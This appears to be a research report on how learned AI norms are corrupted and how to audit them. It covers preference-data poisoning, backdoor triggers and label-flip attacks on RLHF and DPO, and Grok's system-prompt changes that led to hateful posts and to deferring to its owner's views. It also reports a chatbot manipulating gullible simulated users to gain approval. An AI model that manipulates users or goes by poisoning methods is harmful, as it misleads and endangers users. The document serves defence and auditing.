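The problem came from using simulated users' immediate approval as a measure of benefit. None of these users was trying to corrupt the chatbot, and the researchers did not reward manipulation as such. It is uncertain how often such manipulation would happen with real people. The researchers wrote signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, which made them easier to recognise than many real people would be.

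### Grok's instructions

An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour without training it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with a user's message. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that a new instruction told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

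The Decoder reports that the *New York Times* tested Grok under successive instructions from xAI. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok's answers still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the instructions did not override everything it had learned.

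On 8 July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update the previous night had reintroduced old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

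Users, a careless update and the operator's intent may all have played a part. PolitiFact quotes Musk as saying that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated", which puts some of the blame on users. xAI's statement points to a careless update. The operator's intent is harder to separate from that mistake, because the old line about causing offence resembles the instruction that xAI had deliberately added that week. But wanting politically incorrect answers does not mean that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company apologised for the posts.

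xAI reported a further problem with Grok 4, a new version released that month. When users asked what it thought, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes xAI's explanation that the model was trying to align itself with the company. xAI's remedy was another instruction, this time telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

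None of these changes involved inferring a reward from users, but they matter for IRL because a few sentences from the operator can override norms a system has already learned. A shop robot controlled by a language model would have the same weakness, even if it had learned to pay from thousands of honest shoppers.

### One user's ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person's ratings can affect a chatbot that many people rate, using open models with about seven billion parameters. The attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate replies but could not write the replies or directly access the training data. The researchers mixed this user's ratings with ordinary feedback and retrained the model. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 examples.

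| What the false ratings promoted | False answers chosen from two options | False answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | Rose from 5% to as much as 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 false ratings |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 false ratings |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after training | 60% after training |

The results for insecure code are the most worrying, because the model produced the unsafe pattern when asked only to write a program. The researchers suggest that training a model to favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new claim. In a larger test, where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, the model gave false answers to 16 per cent of open questions. The model's score on a general test of its abilities barely changed after the attacks, so the test would not have alerted the operator.

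For the financial news, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 false ratings among about 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false answer 73 per cent of the time. In the ShopWorld example, by contrast, 1 per cent contamination barely changed the inferred reward. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false news ratings had more effect because most of the honest ratings concerned other subjects and so did little to cancel them. In ShopWorld, every honest purchase is evidence against theft. A shop robot that also learned from 10,000 people buying books online might be no better protected against false evidence about trinkets.

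The attack was much weaker with DPO, at 11 per cent on the two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main method's, but the numbers hardly support that. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports a limited effect. In its experiment, 10 per cent of the preference pairs taught a model to express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The model learned the preference but only partly carried it over to its responses to new prompts.

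This may be because DPO changes relative probabilities. Suppose a model gives the attacker's reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the honest reply in the same pair 1 in 10,000. The attacker's reply is ten times as likely as the honest one, but the model still writes something else 99.9 per cent of the time.

These experiments isolate the effect of malicious users, although the researchers chose to train on unfiltered ratings. A commercial provider might detect a user who repeatedly promoted the same false claim, but it should not assume that attacks will always take as much effort as the known ones. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an annotator who can only reverse preferences may be able to produce the same reward function as an existing attack with fewer reversals.

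### How many false preferences an attacker needs

In Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, the researchers calculated how many false comparisons are enough to make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. If there are no honest comparisons and a small error is acceptable, the numbers are roughly

RLHF: λ × (size of the required reward weights)² / 0.28

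DPO: λ × (distance from the reference policy)² / 0.28

Here λ sets how strongly the learner resists large changes. The size of the reward weights is calculated as in Alipanah's bound on the loss, and the distance is how far the policy's parameters must move. If λ is 1, an attacker who needs reward weights of size 5 can succeed against RLHF with about 90 comparisons. Moving a DPO learner a distance of 5 also takes about 90 comparisons, and moving it a distance of 10 takes about 360.

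Honest data makes the attack harder, and the upper limits on the number of false comparisons the attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of honest data. Nika and colleagues also prove that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the attacker's policy gets further from the reference policy, because DPO tends to stay close to its starting point.

This advantage is less useful for large data sets. The formula for DPO's guaranteed minimum subtracts the number of honest comparisons. With 100,000 of them and λ at 1, the minimum is zero unless the attacker's policy is more than about 167 away from the reference policy. Under the paper's assumptions, a distance of 5 can make one reply 22,000 times as likely relative to another, so an attacker could do serious damage at distances where the theorem guarantees no minimum above zero. Nika and colleagues consider the distance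 condition unrestrictive, because an attacker's policy often differs greatly from the reference.

The attacker in these proofs is also unusually capable. It knows the whole environment and can find a pair of replies with any combination of feature differences. Real users have to work with the replies a chatbot gives them, so they might need many more comparisons.

### Raters who exaggerate, and operators who choose them

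Some people give misleading ratings only to get their own way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that pooling comparisons from people with different values can work like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. A rater who prefers reply A to B and B to C can then help A by pretending to like B least, if B is A's main rival. Rules that select an option if it beats every other one head-to-head are less open to this tactic, though they still leave some incentive to misreport.

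An operator can distort the result by choosing who rates which reply, even if every rating is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example in which Alice is stricter than Bob about health advice, and Bob is stricter than Alice about politics. Each has time to judge one reply. If Alice judges the health reply and Bob the political one, the training data will probably contain more "unsafe" judgements than if they swap.

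Liu and colleagues used recorded judgements of chatbot safety to test how far an operator could change a model by choosing who labels which items. In each test, 104 people supplied three judgements each, and every training item received three. The researchers used people's past judgements to predict who would be strict about what, then assigned people to items to raise the number of unsafe labels. They kept the workloads and the gender balance for each item unchanged. A language model trained on the results flagged 72.37 per cent of new replies as unsafe, compared with 15.64 per cent when assignments ignored past judgements. In another division of the same data, the figure rose only from 0 to 5.02 per cent, so the effect depended heavily on the people and items available.

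A second experiment used 48 people's ratings of danger in road videos. The assignments could raise or lower the model's average score by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored judgements reduced this effect.

This isolates the operator's intent, since the raters were honest and the learning method stayed the same. It resembles choosing demonstrators to get a particular reward, but is harder to notice because nobody is left out. An inspector would need to see who judged which items and how many judgements each person gave.

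### Guarantees against attackers

Some defences have a proven limit on the harm an attacker can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that keeps learning while an attacker watches and adapts. At each step, the attacker has a fixed probability of supplying the next piece of data.

In the simplest case, the system estimates an average by moving its estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new rating. If honest ratings average 4 stars and 5 per cent of all ratings are malicious one-star ratings, the estimate settles around 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85. Honest ratings also make the estimate fluctuate, and an attacker who can see the estimate can do more damage by pushing it further in whichever direction it has already strayed.

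Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit, called a certificate, on the average long-run loss that any such attacker can cause. The operator can then choose the learning rate and other settings to balance this limit against accuracy on honest data. In image-recognition tests with 1 to 5 per cent of the data corrupted, every attack they tried caused less loss than the limit.

They also applied the method to reward learning, using HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward was a weighted sum of features that a fixed language model extracted from each prompt and reply. Much IRL uses the same form of reward, but here the learner fitted it to people's scores rather than their behaviour. Well-chosen settings gave lower certified limits than poor ones. The researchers leave deep networks to future work, so the certificates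 do not cover the reward models of large chatbots.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents another defence, which protects DPO against reversed preferences. The operator sets K, the largest number of reversals to guard against. The method calculates how strongly reversing each comparison would affect training and removes the K comparisons with the largest effects. The operator does not need to know which ones the attacker reversed. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight.

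Yang and colleagues prove limits on how far the resulting policy can differ from one trained on all the data without an attack. The proofs cover a simple class of policies and assume that training stays within a bounded region. In their experiments, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the influential ones.

The drawback is that the method removes these comparisons even if nobody has tampered with them. A comparison has more influence when its options differ more in their features, so the method tends to discard those whose options differ most. In ShopWorld, a comparison between buying the trinket and stealing it could be among the first it removes.

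## Checking a system before and after it is deployed

Defences inside the learning algorithm can weaken some attacks on the training data, but they cannot find a missing feature or a wrong label, or stop an operator from changing the system later. The assessor, who decides whether a system is fit for use, therefore needs to check it at several stages.

| Stage | Check | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
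| Before training | Record each demonstration's source and cap its share | One contributor flooding the data | Contributors who work together |
| After inference | Read the weights or rules, then refit without each source | Reversed signs, missing features, one influential source | Wrong labels, and tampering spread over many sources |
| Before release | Test where the norm conflicts with self-interest, and count violations | Agents that behave well only from fear | Untested situations and hidden triggers |
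| In use | Compare the agent's log with independent records | Wrong labels and changed behaviour | Harm that neither record shows |
| Throughout | Two-person approval, a change log and outside audit | Mistakes and lone insiders | An operator who controls everyone involved |

### Where the demonstrations came from

The assessor should begin with a list of every recording the operator made, showing who supplied it, when and where, and whether the operator used it. If the list includes unused recordings, an operator cannot quietly drop the recordings of 97 honest shoppers. The list should also give each file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests keeping such records of origin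 and integrity and controlling who can access the data. A hash can show that nobody has altered a recording since it was listed, but not that the recording was genuine to begin with.

Knowing who gave each demonstration can also improve the learning. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes ILEED, a method that uses demonstrators' identities to estimate each person's skill in each situation, without anyone rating them. A code number for each person is enough, so a shop need not store names.

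A cap on each source's share of the recordings limits how much one source can influence what the agent learns. In the earlier example, three false recordings in a hundred made the agent steal on every visit. A cap of 1 per cent per source would stop one attacker acting alone, but not three working together.

The cap should also apply within each important situation. Suppose that only 12 of 10,000 recordings come from the night shift. An attacker who adds 20 night-time thefts supplies 0.2 per cent of all the data but most of the data about nights. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on a subgroup subpopulation poisoning, and cite an impossibility result for defending against it. With only 12 honest recordings, each one is 8 per cent of the night data, so a cap of 1 per cent cannot work there. The operator would do better to collect more night recordings or write the rule for nights by hand.

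### Reading the result and leaving sources out

Before looking at the inferred weights, the assessor should write down which ones should be positive or negative and which facts the norm depends on, because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any set of weights afterwards. If the reward is a neural network, its weights are not worth reading, but the assessor can compare its output for pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether the trinket is paid for.

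The next step is to refit the reward several times, leaving out a different source each time. Suppose ten shops send ten recordings each, 98 of purchases and two of thefts in total, and an eleventh shop sends ten recordings of thefts.

| Left out | Purchases | Thefts | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 12 | 2.1 |
| A shop with no thefts | 88 | 12 | 2.0 |
| The eleventh shop | 98 | 2 | 3.9 |

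The eleventh shop stands out, which is a reason to look at its recordings. It doesn't prove an attack, because the recordings might show managers collecting stock. If the attacker had instead put one theft into each of the ten shops' recordings, leaving out any one shop would change the gap by at most about 0.2.

Vassilev and colleagues describe an automatic version, called RONI, which excludes a piece of data if adding it makes the model less accurate. To use it for norms, the operator needs a trusted set of cases with known right answers, and whoever writes those answers has a good deal of influence over what the system learns. Refitting can also be slow. Kasenberg and Scheutz's search for temporal logic rules took nine hours, so repeating it with each of the eleven shops left out in turn would take about four days.

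### Testing where the norm costs something

An agent that learned from honest shoppers and one that learned from fearful shoppers behave identically in a well-guarded shop, so the assessor has to test them where capture is less likely. With the trinket at 30 dollars, an agent with the fearful shoppers' reward starts to steal when the chance of capture falls below 0.3. The assessor would see nothing wrong at 0.4 but would see the agent steal on its first visit at 0.05, provided that it had planned for the new conditions.

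The assessor can also measure how strong a learned norm is, by raising the price in a shop with no security at all. An agent that loses 50 by stealing keeps paying up to 50 dollars and steals above that. An agent with a working mask would not steal at any price, and the assessor could move on to ways round the mask:

- Leave a manager's badge within reach.
- Make a payment fail without telling the agent.
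- Put a customer outside the door, to whom the agent could hand unpaid goods.
- Let the agent swap price labels.

None of this is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the assessor does not know the trigger. Some tools search for a pattern that reliably changes a model's output, but they generally assume the pattern is fixed. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. In ShopWorld, for example, a manager's badge and an attacker's coloured sticker can both switch off the rule about payment, and only someone who knows the shop can tell which one should.

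### How much a clean test record proves

If an agent breaks a norm in a fraction q of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n trials is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, the probability of a clean record is 0.0497. A violation rate of 0.1 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. An assessor who sees no violations in 3,000 trials can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For any clean record, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

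The limit rises if the agent breaks the norm during the test. The last column applies this limit to the chain of shops with 10,000 visits a day.

| Violations in 3,000 trials | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Thefts a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 21 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 35 |

A system that commits no thefts in testing could still commit up to ten a day once deployed. The assessor would need about 30,000 trials without a theft to lower that limit to one a day.

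The trials must also be independent. An agent that always takes the best action does the same thing every time it meets the same situation, so repeating one test 3,000 times gives no more information than running it once. If the assessor runs 30 shop layouts 100 times each, and the layout determines what the agent does, there are only 30 independent trials and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent.

The measured violation rate applies only to situations like those in the test. If the cameras fail on one visit in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 visits has a 3 per cent chance of including a failure. The assessor therefore has to stage such situations and report them separately, because the violation rate with the cameras off does not apply to ordinary visits.

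If an operator retrains the agent after finding a violation and repeats the same tests until it passes, the operator has partly trained it to pass those tests. The assessor should keep some tests secret and restart the count after any change to the reward, the labels or the mask.

### Looking for poisoned demonstrations

Robust estimation aims to learn correctly even if an attack is in the data. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* does this for behaviour cloning, using a "median of means":

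1. Divide the recorded actions into small batches at random.
2. For each batch, calculate how much better one candidate policy predicts the actions than a rival policy does.
3. Take the batch where this difference is the median, and adjust both policies to predict that batch better.
4. Divide the data again and repeat.

A batch may contain at most 1 / (3d) actions, where d is the contamination ratio. The false actions can then spoil no more than a third of the batches, so they cannot control the median. At 10 per cent contamination, the limit is three actions per batch. The operator has to guess d beforehand. The paper defines the problem for any d below one half, but the rule does not allow even one action per batch when d is above one third.

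In a test with Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the method performed nearly as well with up to 20 per cent of its data corrupted as cloning did with clean data, while ordinary cloning got much worse when data was corrupted. The proven upper bound on the method's error includes a term that grows with the level of corruption and does not shrink as more clean data is added.

If the ShopWorld sample with 11.8 per cent thefts were split into batches of three, about 69 per cent of the batches would contain no theft, so the median batch would show only purchases, as it would in the clean sample. This method would remove a legitimate exception for managers along with the attack, as the trimmed mean did.

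Other methods protect rewards learned from comparisons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a correction, δ (delta), to the difference between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each comparison has its own δ, and the method assumes that most are zero. If the learned reward for buying is 4 units higher than the reward for stealing, the formula gives an answer in favour of stealing a probability of 1.8 per cent. The learner could account for such an answer by lowering its estimate of the reward for buying, or by setting δ to 6 for that comparison, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. The assessor can also examine the answers whose corrections are not zero.

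*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the reward to the raters' answers, sets aside the answers that match it worst, and fits it again. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error in the weights has an upper bound nearly proportional to the share of corrupted answers. Neither approach can distinguish dishonest raters from a sincere minority, such as the few who know about the manager's exception.

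Anomaly detection looks for bad demonstrations. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight and lets the learner exclude those that look adversarial. *Divide and Repair* (2023) rejects only the suspicious parts of a demonstration, so the rest can still be used. Its classifier uses two measures: how often a path visits each situation, and how far the path strays from the expected one. The researchers trained it on 400 paths, but it is supervised, so someone must first supply examples of tampering.

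Alipanah made a preliminary attempt to separate good demonstrations from malicious ones without labelled examples. A neural network learned to compress each demonstration into a short list of numbers (64 for Four Rooms and 128 for CliffWorld) and to reconstruct the actions from it. When Alipanah plotted these lists in two dimensions, the good and malicious demonstrations in Four Rooms formed separate groups, which moved further apart as the attacker was allowed to deviate more. In CliffWorld, where mistakes are much more serious, the two kinds overlapped, and the good demonstrations split into several small groups.

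This comparison is weak evidence that attacks are harder to detect where they do most harm. The Four Rooms plots included attackers with limits of up to 300, ten times the loosest limit in the damage experiments, who should be easy to spot. The CliffWorld plots included limits as tight as 0.1, at which an attacker can do little. The network also went through the training data 1,000 times for Four Rooms but only 100 times for CliffWorld. Alipanah judged the separation by eye, with the malicious demonstrations already marked in colour, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

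A detector's false-alarm rate matters as well as its detection rate, because most demonstrations are honest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recordings are false, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 18 false recordings and 49 honest ones. Deleting all 67 would cut the share of false recordings from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but the 49 would probably include the most unusual honest behaviour, so a person should review the flagged recordings before any are deleted.

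According to Vassilev and colleagues, filtering works best against attackers who control a large share of the data, and less well against stealthy ones. Voting can guarantee that a limited number of false recordings won't change a decision. The operator divides the recordings among 51 separate models, so that each false recording can affect only one of them. If the models vote 45 to 6 that the agent should pay, an attacker with 19 false recordings can reduce the majority to 26 to 25 but cannot overturn it. The guarantee covers only this decision, and each model learns from about a fiftieth of the data.

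### Watching the system in use

After release, the assessor should compare the agent's log with records that the agent cannot change. If the log lists a trinket as paid for, there should be a till receipt. If one "paid" label in fifty is wrong, checking 149 randomly chosen labels gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If the agent hands goods to someone outside and neither the log nor the till records it, the comparison will not reveal it.

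If someone discovers a violation, a technique called poison forensics can help trace it to the training data responsible. Vassilev and colleagues present this as an extra layer of defence for when the others fail. It is much more useful if the operator kept the list of sources, because the investigator can then examine everything else supplied by the person who supplied that data.

A system that keeps learning needs closer attention, because it can change the behaviour it learns from. Shoppers who notice a robot watching them may pay more often, and the new recordings will make them look more honest than they are. The simplest precaution is to collect new data continuously but update the agent only at intervals, repeating the tests each time. Bose and colleagues calculate limits on the damage from attackers who adapt to such updates, but they choose the protective settings using other data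 sets that resemble the new one. A chain could use recordings from its existing shops, but the settings might work badly in a new shop if its customers behave differently.

### Restraining the operator

The checks so far assume that the operator wants to know the results. Some operators may not, so the written norms, the mask and the labelling function should be kept outside the learning loop, where training cannot alter them. A poisoned recording then cannot change the rule about payment, and anyone who wants to change it has to do so openly.

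Changes to these parts, or to the reward, should need approval from two people who do not report to the same manager. A log should record what changed, who approved it and why, and a copy should go immediately to someone outside the company. These precautions are ordinary in banking and work well against mistakes and a single dishonest technician, but two people who want the same change can still make it.

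An outside auditor can retrain the system from the listed recordings and compare the result with the installed version. If the recordings imply a gap of 3.9 in favour of buying and the robot contains −3.9, someone has reversed the sign. The auditor should take robots from shops without warning, since an operator could prepare an unaltered one for inspection. Retraining is less conclusive for neural networks because chance affects the result. Vassilev and colleagues say that defending against someone who controls the training code or its settings is an open challenge, partly because this randomness makes programs hard to verify.

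Vanderelst and Winfield thought that the law, not engineering, should stop a determined designer. They see robots as tools and hold that people must always be responsible for how robots behave. They are right that the law is needed to stop an operator who controls both the robot and the log. But their own robot turned hostile after a change to one line of code, and requiring a second person's approval makes such a change harder. Engineering can also produce the evidence a court would need, though someone outside the company must still be able to demand the log and punish an operator who falsified it.

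### What the law and standards require

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield found no binding code for robotics, although product liability law already applied to robots. The European Union's AI Act has since introduced binding rules, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists four duties that bear on learned norms. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that may well exclude a shop robot.

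- The system must perform consistently throughout its life, with appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people.
- If it keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
- It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

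The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed, to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. But Article 15 sets no maximum violation rate, so it is unclear whether 3,000 trials without a violation are enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

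The duty to resist tampering does not cover a provider who reverses its own robot's reward, because the provider is not an unauthorised third party, but other legal rules may. The Act bans some harmful practices, including exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and an owner who uses a robot to steal still commits theft.

As of December 2026, the Article 15 duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

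| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

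The third row could exempt many older systems. An operator might argue that retraining a robot on new demonstrations leaves its design unchanged, even if the robot then behaves quite differently.

The amendment also moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate rules for machinery, and that these should apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements are to include the Act's provisions on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

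Outside audit now has some legal force. The EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises, enter business premises, copy records and order operators to give access to their systems. It can fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other systems.

NIST's guide is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Its value to an assessor is as a checklist of attacks, which it classifies by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of learning they target. Its four main types of poisoning all have counterparts in ShopWorld:

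| Type | Example | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Flooding the data with thefts | Ordinary performance tests |
| Targeted | Adding thefts only at night | Separate caps and tests for each situation |
| Backdoor | Teaching the agent to steal when it sees a sticker | Records of sources, and inspection of the trained model |
| Model poisoning | Changing a weight directly | The change log, and retraining by an auditor |

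Researchers developed most of the guide's backdoor defences for image classifiers, using triggers that always look the same. An assessor would have to find out whether these defences work on a reward learned from people's behaviour.
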